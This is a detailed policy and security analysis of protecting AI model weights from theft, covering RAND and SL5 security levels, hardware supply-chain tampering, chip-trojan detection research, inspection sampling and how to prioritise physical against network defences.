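RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more optimistic about what can be built now. It proposes SL5 facilities that only run finished models, using proven technologies such as data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. This goal is narrower than that of the draft standard, which also covers training and research. The facilities would run fixed software and restrict physical access and outside connections, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The report proposes detailed design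 and prototyping as next steps, so the proposal is not yet evidence that such a facility would stop a state.

### Gaps in the official standards

NIST's draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239 (Guo and Tomlinson), covers only the computing environment, meaning how people access and manage the machines, how the machines process data and where they store it. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel to "a correlative initiative", for which it gives no name or timetable. It describes a security framework for the whole data centre as ongoing work. NIST took comments on the draft from 27 July to 25 September 2026.

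The division is not complete, because Guo and Tomlinson's list of threats includes tampered hardware, altered firmware and insiders. Their proposed solutions include roots of trust, confidential computing and continuous checks on users and devices, but do not cover how to choose a hardware supplier or inspect a delivery. They also conclude that no established standards exist specifically for AI data centre security, so a developer that wants an official American benchmark for these physical threats has to adapt one written for another purpose.

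In *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a review of existing standards, the think tank Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise of the management systems, including baseboard management controllers, can spread across a whole cluster. It also says that current standards don't do enough to protect checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training in case a run fails. This matters for physical security because a drive with a checkpoint on it is a portable copy of the model.

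The review also notes that buyers have limited bargaining power because only a few companies make the key AI hardware. This affects the SL5 draft because Thiergart and colleagues want developers to press chip makers for new security features, and a single developer may not be able to insist. Several large buyers asking for the same features would have a better chance, which is a practical argument for a shared standard.

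*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another American think tank, proposes that NIST write such a standard with industry, the defence and homeland security departments and the NSA. It also proposes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, appoint two programme managers, one for AI hardware security and one for physical supply-chain security. NIST's draft partly fulfils the first proposal. The DARPA appointments would address the shortage of suitable accelerators, which a standard alone cannot fix.

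### What developers have said publicly

In 2024, RAND observed that AI developers' safety frameworks often defined their levels by the attackers a model should be secure against, but did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. A developer with such a framework might promise protection against criminals without specifying whether anyone sweeps the building or inspects new servers. The observation is more than two years old, so it is weak evidence about developers' current policies.

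Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes a case in which a model's owner wants to keep its weights secret without having to trust the company that hosts it, and the host wants to assure the owner that it cannot read them. Achieving this would help against a dishonest cloud administrator, but the goal does not commit Anthropic to defending against someone with an interposer.

Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, which suggests that their companies take the subject seriously. According to the acknowledgements, contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft, so their involvement does not commit either company to its measures.

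Actual practice may also fall short of RAND's lower levels. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. This would fail SL2, and a thief could get the weights from a laptop in a hotel room without having to pass the data centre's guards. The speaker expects the practice to decline. The speaker also gives a personal estimate of developers' current security level, noting that the information is "not publicly stated anywhere". Outsiders therefore have little basis for checking whether a developer has reached a given level.

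### Are the higher levels worth the cost?

Neither RAND's 2024 report nor the SL5 draft estimates the total cost of these measures, but RAND does give staff numbers. At SL3, the security team should have at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. At SL4, it should have about 100 people, and it can also veto decisions about products and the workplace. At SL5, staff may not break a security rule even to restore a service that is down.

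The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5, especially about measures that would harm productivity, collaboration or company culture. Some thought RAND's SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If either group is right, much of the spending on the highest levels would be wasted.

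Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said that a model could not be secure unless the number was in the low tens, and others considered this unnecessary or impractical. RAND's SL3 measures are a compromise. Up to 100 people may run any code on the weights, with a limit on how much data they can take out; up to 50 may work directly with the weights on an isolated network; and up to 20 may make copies. Most researchers can therefore keep working with a model without being able to steal it, which answers much of the objection to a low limit.

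The limits on outgoing data were just as controversial. RAND suggests that, at SL4, the data leaving a protected system each year should not exceed about 5 percent of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model this is 50 gigabytes, or roughly 8 billion words of English. That should be plenty for an internal research team, but a system serving millions of customers would soon reach the limit. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping data-heavy work inside the enclave and removing unnecessary material, such as a model's written reasoning, before sending out results, which works well for internal research but poorly for a popular public service.

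Training a model across several sites is harder to reconcile with the SL5 draft. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can train a model together in close to real time. The draft requires each Weight Enclave to be in a single building and large transfers between enclaves to go on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training could exchange updates once a day on such drives, but they call the idea speculative and admit that the transfer rule may make distributed training infeasible. They ask for evidence on whether long-distance links could be made safe enough to relax the rule.

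The draft bars researchers from running untested code inside a Weight Enclave but lets them run it in confined environments on the wider SL5 Network. This protects the weights without requiring a full security review of every experiment, although staff would still have to work inside a Red Zone.

A developer that spends early may also pay for protection it never needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tell organisations to weigh each algorithmic insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it, and make no general recommendation about which insights to protect. The same reasoning applies to weights. RAND generally advises developers to complete one level before investing in the next, but to start early on any advanced measures they could not otherwise finish in time. The case for starting now is therefore strongest for the building's structure, the design of accelerators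 and contracts with suppliers. It is much weaker for armed guards, phone bans and weekly inspections, which a developer can introduce when it has a model that justifies them.

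## Can altered hardware be caught before it handles weights?

A developer can catch some altered hardware, but every check misses some alterations, and the most thorough checks are too slow to use on every server. The best time to check is after delivery and before the server receives any keys.

The table gives rough expectations for four kinds of check against a competent attacker.

| Alteration | Seals and custody records | Signed factory inventory | Attestation | Physical examination |
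|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware rewritten in a warehouse | May show that someone opened the crate | Could miss it | Good chance of finding it | Would probably miss it |
| Network card swapped for another model in a warehouse | May show that someone opened the crate | Good chance of finding it | May find it | Good chance of finding it |
| Interposer added in a warehouse | May show that someone opened the crate | Would miss it | Would miss it | Good chance if someone opens the case |
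| Circuit altered inside a chip at the factory | Would miss it | Would miss it | Would probably miss it | Possible, but usually destroys the chip |

### Seals and custody records

A custody record lists who held a shipment, where and when, so the buyer can ask the carrier about an unexplained delay. Tamper-evident packaging has seals that visibly break or change when someone opens the crate. The manufacturer can send the seal numbers and photographs separately so the receiving staff can compare them with what arrives.

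These checks begin only when the manufacturer closes the crate, so they can't reveal tampering at the factory. They also fail against someone who can copy or move a seal. The NSA repackaged the equipment it intercepted, and the accused server smugglers allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels.

Buying from an approved seller does not guarantee untampered hardware either. In October 2026 Ledger, which makes small devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency, announced that thieves had used implants in some of its wallets to steal about $102 million. *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?* (Zetter, 2026) reports that an authorised reseller in Malaysia had sold those wallets, and that others with implants turned up in Germany. The implants could expose the phrases that restore access to an account and could bypass authenticity checks, according to *Ledger Confirms Hardware Wallet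 Tampering Amid $86M Crypto Theft Reports* (Ofonagoro, 2026). A wallet is much easier to intercept than a rack of servers, but weights might be stolen in a similar way, with a small implant exposing a short secret that unlocks them.

Seals can also help after delivery, for example by showing that a technician opened a server without permission. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends research into making installed accelerators tamper-evident with specialised seals and cameras.

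### Comparing parts with the factory's list

An interceptor can't edit a signed inventory of parts, like the one in NIST's demonstration, without invalidating the manufacturer's signature. But the buyer's software can only compare the inventory with parts that identify themselves. Securing Hardware's *Do I Have a Hardware Implant?* estimates that a server motherboard has at least 10 components with firmware, 100 active logic components and 1,000 passive ones, such as resistors. Even if every component with firmware identified itself, the software would check only about 1% of the parts. Checking them is disproportionately useful because they are some of the most capable parts, but it leaves many places to hide an implant.

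An interceptor might also give an altered network card the original card's serial number. A component with its own private key is harder to imitate, because it can prove its identity by signing a random number. The interceptor could still leave the genuine component in place and add other hardware next to it.

### Attestation as an acceptance test

A developer can refuse to give a new server any keys until it passes attestation. The developer's verification system sends the server a fresh random number, and the server must return a signed report containing that number and a digital fingerprint of each piece of firmware the root of trust has measured. The random number prevents the server from reusing an old report.

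Comparing a device's firmware fingerprint with the developer's list of accepted values is a strong check for firmware that someone rewrote in transit, because even a tiny change produces a different fingerprint. The check is weaker against genuine firmware with a known flaw, which will match unless the developer removes that version from the list. A report forged with a stolen attestation key would also pass.

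The system must also measure the firmware the device is actually running. Zetter (2026) reports in *Trezor Wallets Also Compromised with Implants* that the hardware specialist Joe Grand found implants in two Trezor cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers had replaced the main chip with one that chose from about a dozen preset recovery phrases instead of generating a random one. In one wallet, a separate memory card held genuine firmware for the integrity check. Both wallets came from unauthorised sellers. A root of trust with a private key fused into the chip should resist this trick, because a replacement chip would not have the key.

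Caliptra is a root of trust with an open design, so outside experts can look for flaws in its circuit design and code. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data centre equipment. Chip companies can build it into their processors and accelerators. When the chip starts, Caliptra measures firmware before it runs, derives keys from the measurements, and signs reports of the measurements. If several companies use Caliptra, a developer can apply similar checks to chips from different suppliers.

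Reviewing the published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, so someone still has to trust or inspect the finished chip. Caliptra also can't verify a component that provides no data about itself. An interposer on a memory slot can copy signals without changing any firmware, so the server would send an accurate report and still leak data.

### Looking for changes inside a chip

Inspectors can find most changes in a chip if they have its design files and are willing to destroy it. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) on four chips made with successively finer manufacturing processes. One team made ten changes per chip, adding four logic cells (small circuits that carry out simple operations) and replacing six others. The team could not alter finished chips, so it changed the design files so that they no longer matched the chips, according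 to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

The second team didn't know where the changes were. It removed silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the exposed cells with an electron microscope and used software to compare the images with the design files.

| Process | Cells on the chip | Changes found | False alarms | Time to take the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
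| 90 nanometres | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | About 34 hours |
| 65 nanometres | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | About 23 hours |
| 40 nanometres | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | About 53 hours |
| 28 nanometres | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | About 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the chip with the finest features. There were 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for an expert to review.

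Time is a bigger problem, because the team examined areas of only one to two square millimetres, and a large AI accelerator can have about 800 square millimetres of silicon. At the team's pace on the 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years, to photograph the accelerator. Faster microscopes exist, but current accelerators also have much finer features.

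A developer is also unlikely to have the design files. *COVERT* (2026) points out that existing detection methods need a trusted reference design, access to the chip's internal design, or design changes that make checking easier. A company that buys commercial chips normally has none of these.

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues analysed the same images with a better method. The method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the original team had missed, but it produced more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip.

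Dorschel and colleagues also found a more fundamental limit. The changes in the first experiment were placed at random, whereas a skilled attacker would choose replacements that look like the originals. Among the cells available for the 28-nanometre chip, the new method could not tell apart five pairs that do different jobs. In a design for a small processor, swapping two cells would give every program full privileges. They didn't manufacture the altered processor, but their result suggests that sharper images alone won't solve the problem.

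The chip's designer can counter this particular attack by excluding the nine cell types in those pairs. Doing so increased the processor's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. But the designer has to do this before manufacture, so an AI developer can only ask for it.

### Tests that leave the equipment intact

According to *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, X-rays can show the connections inside a board and reveal components hidden between its layers. X-rays are less practical for finding tiny changes within a chip. Dorschel and colleagues say the sharpest X-ray methods need a particle accelerator as their source.

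Electrical tests check for changes in how a board or chip responds to current. *PDNPulse* (2022) describes a test that distinguished three genuine Intel network adapters from three counterfeits. But the counterfeits contained cheap parts, so they were probably easier to detect than a genuine card with a carefully made implant. Harrison and colleagues found few measurements of how such methods perform against realistic attacks, and no comprehensive studies of how manufacturing differences or the environment affect them.

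In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a microcontroller's power use could reveal tampered firmware. They trained a machine-learning model on 1,600 power recordings of the chip encrypting data with its normal firmware, then tested it on firmware with several malicious changes. The model flagged 93.2% of the tampered recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

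Detection rates varied widely between changes. At the same false-alarm rate, the model detected every recording of one hidden function and 99.8% of recordings with an added delay. It detected only 52.6% of recordings in which the firmware altered a single bit of the encrypted output, and none with a backdoor command that the test never ran. All the recordings came from one chip in one session, so the percentages don't show how well the method would work across thousands of chips. An AI server also has far more activity to interpret.

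Other researchers are putting sensors inside the equipment. *ChipletQuake* (2025) uses circuits on one piece of silicon to detect tampering with neighbouring pieces in the same package, or with the layer that connects them. This could eventually suit accelerators, which often combine several pieces of silicon, but the tests used reprogrammable chips. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) describes earlier work in which radio waves detected tampering inside a running server. After a server passes its first inspection, such a sensor could monitor it for tampering during repairs.

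### How many servers would a developer have to inspect?

Detailed examinations can take days or weeks per device, so organisations generally use them on small samples, according to Thummala and colleagues. Suppose someone has altered five of the 10,000 servers a developer receives, and the developer inspects 500 at random. Each altered server has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all five are left out is about 77% (0.95^5). Even a perfect inspection would therefore have only about a 23% chance of finding any of them. For a 95% chance, the developer would have to inspect about 4,500 servers.

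An imperfect test lowers the odds further. The table shows the chance of finding at least one altered server.

| Altered servers | Chance that the test spots an alteration | 500 inspected | 4,500 inspected | All 10,000 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 100% | 23% | 95% | 100% |
| Five | 50% | 12% | 72% | 97% |
| Five | 20% | 5% | 38% | 67% |
| One | 100% | 5% | 45% | 100% |

If five of 10,000 servers have been altered, a mediocre test on every server can be much better than a perfect test on a small sample. This assumes the test has a separate chance of catching each altered server. If all five contain the same implant and the test can't detect it, checking all 10,000 won't help. Testing every server also produces more false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 100 good servers, and staff would have to examine each one more closely.

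An attacker who alters one chosen server is harder to catch, because the developer would have to inspect 9,500 servers to have a 95% chance of finding it. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns that a chip factory could alter only a small part of a batch and probably evade standard tests.

A developer can destructively test only a small sample of its chips, since it needs working servers. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) says such tests need the buyer to randomly select which chips to destroy. This can expose a widespread alteration but is unlikely to catch a single altered chip.

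The developer is more likely to catch altered hardware if it inspects every machine that will manage keys and a sample of the rest. It can also choose at random, after delivery, which servers will hold weights. If only 100 of the 10,000 servers will hold them, an attacker who altered one server without knowing its future role would have a 1% chance of having altered one of the 100. Random assignment works less well for a developer that runs its most valuable model on most of its machines.

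### Limiting the damage from a missed implant

Harrison and colleagues reviewed more than 50 attacks on circuit boards and concluded that sound design could have prevented most of them. They recommend that chips verify each other's identities and encrypt the data they exchange, and that designers use tamper detection to protect whatever those measures leave exposed. An implant on an encrypted link can't read the data, however small or well hidden it is. Encryption can't protect simple parts such as power regulators, and it works only if the chips themselves are trustworthy. But attacking a chip usually costs much more than attacking a board, whose features are a hundred to a million times larger.

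The draft SL5 standard applies the same idea to AI. Thiergart and colleagues want data to stay encrypted until it is inside the accelerator. For connections between sites, they require two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers. If each device had an independent 1% chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that both did would be 0.01%. The real benefit would be smaller if both suppliers bought the same chip or used the same warehouse.

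Using different suppliers helps only if the attacker has to defeat both. If a developer instead buys half its servers from each of two manufacturers and puts a full copy of the weights on each one, an attacker needs to compromise only one manufacturer. With the same 1% chance for each manufacturer, the risk that at least one is compromised rises to almost 2%.

A cap on outgoing data and a separate key for each server also limit the damage. Neither measure stops an altered accelerator from reading the weights, because the accelerator has to decrypt them to run the model. The cap would still slow the copying, giving the developer more time to notice it.

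## How much attention do these routes deserve compared with network intrusion?

Most thieves who want data steal it over a network, because that is usually cheaper and safer than sending someone to the building. Whether a developer can therefore sensibly spend almost nothing on securing shipping routes and inspecting servers depends on who wants the weights and how well the developer already protects its network.

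### What breach statistics cover

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (Hylender, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) uses records from almost a hundred contributors. It covers more than 22,600 breaches, meaning confirmed disclosures of data, from November 2024 to October 2025. Hacking played a part in 64% of them and malware in 63%, and many involved both. Only 88 breaches, about 0.4%, came from lost or stolen equipment, and outsiders were responsible for 13% of those, or about 11. Employees lose devices roughly four times as often as thieves steal them.

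The 88 breaches are not a full count of physical attacks. Verizon defines physical actions as deliberate threats involving "proximity, possession or force", which would also include planted devices. An earlier edition put physical tampering in a separate category, with card skimmers on cash machines and fuel pumps as typical examples. RAND's figure of almost 12 percent for breaches with a physical element is about 30 times as high as Verizon's, which shows how much such estimates depend on definitions and sources.

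The breach count is also unstable. According to Verizon's *Lost and Stolen Assets*, the share of these incidents confirmed as breaches once rose from about 8% to 91% in a year. It fell from 82% in the 2025 edition to 17% in the 2026 edition. At the 82% rate, the latest 525 incidents would have produced about 430 breaches instead of 88. The share probably fell partly because victims often couldn't tell whether anyone had read the data on a missing device.

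Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to the 2026 report, warns readers not to treat a percentage of breaches as a probability of attack. An attack enters the data only if it succeeds, someone notices it and a contributor learns of it. Classified breaches are also less likely to appear. The figures are therefore good evidence that ordinary criminals rarely need to touch a victim's equipment, but weak evidence about states.

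Breach statistics are also a poor guide to the damage from model theft. ASIS's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports a global average of $6 million per breach, based on IBM's research on 602 organisations, while training Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. A model's high value is a reason to spend more on security overall, but it doesn't by itself favour physical defences, because a model stolen over the network is just as great a loss. It affects the choice of defences mainly by attracting states, which are better able to use physical routes.

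### Remote attacks are easier to repeat

A hacker abroad can make many attempts from the same desk and attack many victims at once. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the first author of RAND's 2024 report, describes the SolarWinds hack. The attackers, believed to be a Russian espionage group, used one supplier's software updates to put backdoors into 18,000 organisations. They then installed further malware in more than 200 that they considered valuable. A team intercepting hardware would have had to open at least one shipment for each victim to reach the same organisations.

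States use easy routes when they find them. In Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, espionage was the motive in about 61% of basic attacks on web applications, compared with 10–20% in the previous couple of years. Most of these breaches involved stolen passwords. Better reporting may explain part of the increase.

Many organisations leave themselves open to network intrusion. According to Verizon, in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws they had from CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and the median time for a full fix was 43 days. A frontier developer should do better. But Nevo, who wants much stronger physical security, also says in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that software flaws cause a large share of intrusions, and that leading AI companies may have up to billions of lines of code to protect.

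AI is making familiar attacks easier to carry out. Verizon worked with Anthropic to study 793 attackers who had misused Anthropic's models. The median attacker sought help with about 15 techniques, and less than 2.5% of the observations involved rare techniques. This help is most useful to someone working through a computer, since a burglar still has to enter the building in person.

Most companies therefore have a strong case for putting network security first. Hylender and colleagues recommend patching promptly, keeping track of equipment and suppliers, and practising responses to incidents. But they are writing for organisations in general, and they don't argue that AI developers can ignore physical attacks.

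### Who takes the risk of arrest?

The risk of arrest deters states less from interdiction than from burglary, because they can intercept hardware at a warehouse or airport on their own territory.

The deterrent is weaker still if, as RAND assumes, a capable attacker can anonymously hire local criminals. Suppose a break-in has a 30% chance of ending in arrest. If the state sends its own officers, it faces a 30% chance of a diplomatic crisis. If it hires burglars, and the police can trace only one arrest in ten back to the state, the chance of a crisis falls to 3%.

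The chance of failure remains at least 30%, and may be higher because the burglars have less training. A failed attempt still warns the developer. Hired criminals are also better suited to grabbing a laptop or leaving a device behind than to altering a circuit board and resealing the crate. The assumption is therefore a reason to take simple break-ins more seriously, but it changes little about the risk from interdiction.

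North Korea's IT workers have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies, while local accomplices looked after the laptops those companies supplied. Verizon roughly estimates that there may be a few thousand such workers. Their activity shows that a state can find local help and place an insider in a company without sending anyone to the office. It isn't evidence of a campaign to steal weights, because most of the known activity was meant to earn wages.

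### Does the lack of public cases matter?

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that some state has already used altered hardware against an AI company. If such an operation had a 10% chance of becoming public by now, the lack of a known case should reduce the estimate to about 47%. If it had an 80% chance, the estimate should fall to about 17%.

Known interdiction operations stayed secret for a long time, so the lower chance of exposure is more realistic for interdiction and the estimate should barely change. Burglary is easier to detect, since staff are likely to notice a broken door or a missing drive.

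Even then, the public may not find out. Most AI companies don't have to report security incidents, according to Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich's IAPS report on AI data centres. They note that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker was acting alone.

However, secrecy is not evidence that attacks are happening. With the same 10% chance of exposure, a developer should lower an initial estimate of 5% to about 4.5% if no attack comes to light. A much higher estimate needs some other basis, such as a state's known methods and its interest in AI.

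Network attacks are undercounted too. The SolarWinds attackers had access for about 14 months before anyone caught them, and RAND says most long-running intrusions by sophisticated groups last for years before discovery. Undercounting is a reason to give physical defences more attention only if physical attacks are harder to detect than network attacks. This is probably true of altered hardware, because few buyers open their servers to look for implants, but less true of burglary.

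### How long is a stolen model useful?

If a developer releases a better model every few months, a thief who spends a year on an operation may end up with an old one. This matters most to a company or country trying to compete commercially. Even so, Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a stolen model could put a thief years ahead of where they would otherwise have been.

The argument is much weaker for dangerous uses, because a model that can help someone cause mass casualties remains dangerous after its developer releases a better one. Nevo says this kind of misuse worries him most.

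Rapid AI progress reduces the value of a drive stolen once, but an implant in a server may expose each new model the developer loads onto it. A slow operation could therefore still be worthwhile if it gives the attacker lasting access.

### Are physical attacks cheap for states?

A state that already has interception teams pays little extra for another operation. RAND cites a 2013 *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of physical and digital implants.

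But states can reuse their hacking tools too. RAND gives the example of a browser exploit that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. An agency that already has one can use it against more targets until someone fixes the flaw. Existing capabilities make interdiction affordable for a state, but not cheaper than hacking. An agency also has a limited number of trained teams, and sending one after an AI developer may mean giving up another target.

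### Better network security may push thieves towards hardware

The substitution argument is that an attacker who can no longer get in over the network will try something else. It is the best reason for a well-defended developer to spend more on physical security.

Suppose stealing a model over the network would cost a state $2 million, including the risks, and stealing it through altered hardware would cost $5 million. The developer then improves its network security until that route costs $20 million. The state can switch to hardware, so its cheapest option now costs only $3 million more than before. Further spending on network security won't help until the developer makes the hardware route harder too.

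The order in which defenders secure these routes matters, because making the hardware route ten times more expensive won't stop a thief who can still use the network route for $2 million.

Attackers do adapt in this way, at least within networks. The *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* describes how they get around logins that require a second proof of identity. In one set of Microsoft 365 records, the most common method, used in 31% of these attacks, was stealing the digital token that keeps a user logged in.

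There is less evidence that attackers switch from networks to physical access. The NSA used supply-chain operations against isolated networks, and the "nearest neighbor" hackers turned to their target's Wi-Fi when they couldn't log in over the internet. These cases show that isolation can change an attacker's method, but not how often. An attacker might instead bribe an employee, choose a less secure developer or give up.

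Some thefts require both physical access and network intrusion. A thief may need an encryption key from the network and a drive from the building, so better security on either route makes the whole theft harder.

### Some decisions cannot wait

Buildings and accelerators take years to change, and Grunewald and Brass Gershovich say building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. American data centre operators increased their spending on physical assets by 40% from 2022 to 2024, so they are making many of these decisions now.

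A developer can compare the costs of acting now and acting later even if it is unsure about the threat. Suppose shielding a server hall costs $10 million during construction or $50 million afterwards. Installing the shielding during construction is cheaper on average if there is more than a 20% chance that the developer will eventually need it. The case for doing so is stronger if the developer might not have time to add it later.

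Grunewald and Brass Gershovich consider hardware supply-chain and side-channel attacks neglected, partly because responsibility for preventing them is divided among many companies. They also want governments to move the production of key components out of China. Nevo argues that no existing facility can make full use of frontier AI while defending it against the most capable states. He says the United States is years away from being able to protect such systems.

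Neither argument shows that an attack is likely. Given this uncertainty, Nevo suggests developing the tools now without necessarily deploying them all. He recommends mapping shipping routes to find where tampering could occur, and building small pilot facilities before full-scale ones, which would cost tens of billions of dollars.

He also argues that companies left alone will spend less than the public needs, because other people would suffer much of the harm from a theft and a company that spends heavily may fall behind its competitors. This is a good reason for governments to pay for some of the research, but it isn't enough to determine how much they should spend.

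### Priorities for three kinds of developer

The right balance depends on the value of the weights, the likely attackers and how much of the equipment the developer controls.

| Developer | Main attackers to plan for | First priority | Physical measures to take now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up renting cloud servers | OC1 to OC3 | Cloud accounts and software updates | Encrypt laptops, keep weights off them, and ask the cloud company about repairs and disposal |
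| Large developer with its own sites | OC3 and OC4, with OC5 a growing concern | Network security and limits on insiders | Control visitors, repairs and drives, check new servers, and design new sites for stronger security |
| Isolated weight store | OC5 | Insiders, hardware and the building | Inspect equipment, protect deliveries, escort visitors and search for hidden devices |

A start-up should spend most of its security budget on its accounts and software. In one set of cloud records that Verizon examined, 37% of organisations had an administrator account on rented infrastructure that didn't require a second proof of identity. Requiring one is cheap, whereas the start-up probably can't inspect the cloud company's servers even if it offers to pay. If its model becomes valuable enough to interest a state, the start-up may need to move to a more specialised provider.

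A large developer needs defences against both physical theft and network intrusion because it has many employees, contractors and machines. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris an example in which 50 employees can copy the weights and each has a 98% chance of never leaking them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody leaks them is about 36%. Letting fewer people copy the weights therefore helps against both a remote thief who recruits an employee and a technician who might carry out a drive.

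Breach statistics from ordinary companies are a poor guide to the risks facing an isolated weight store, because an attacker has to get a person, a device or a signal across the air gap. Physical security and insider controls therefore deserve at least as much attention as network security. The store still needs strict limits on outgoing data, in case an implant gets through. Nevo proposes that American intelligence and military agencies test important AI systems every quarter, using break-ins as well as hacking. These tests would give the operator direct evidence of which route is currently easiest.
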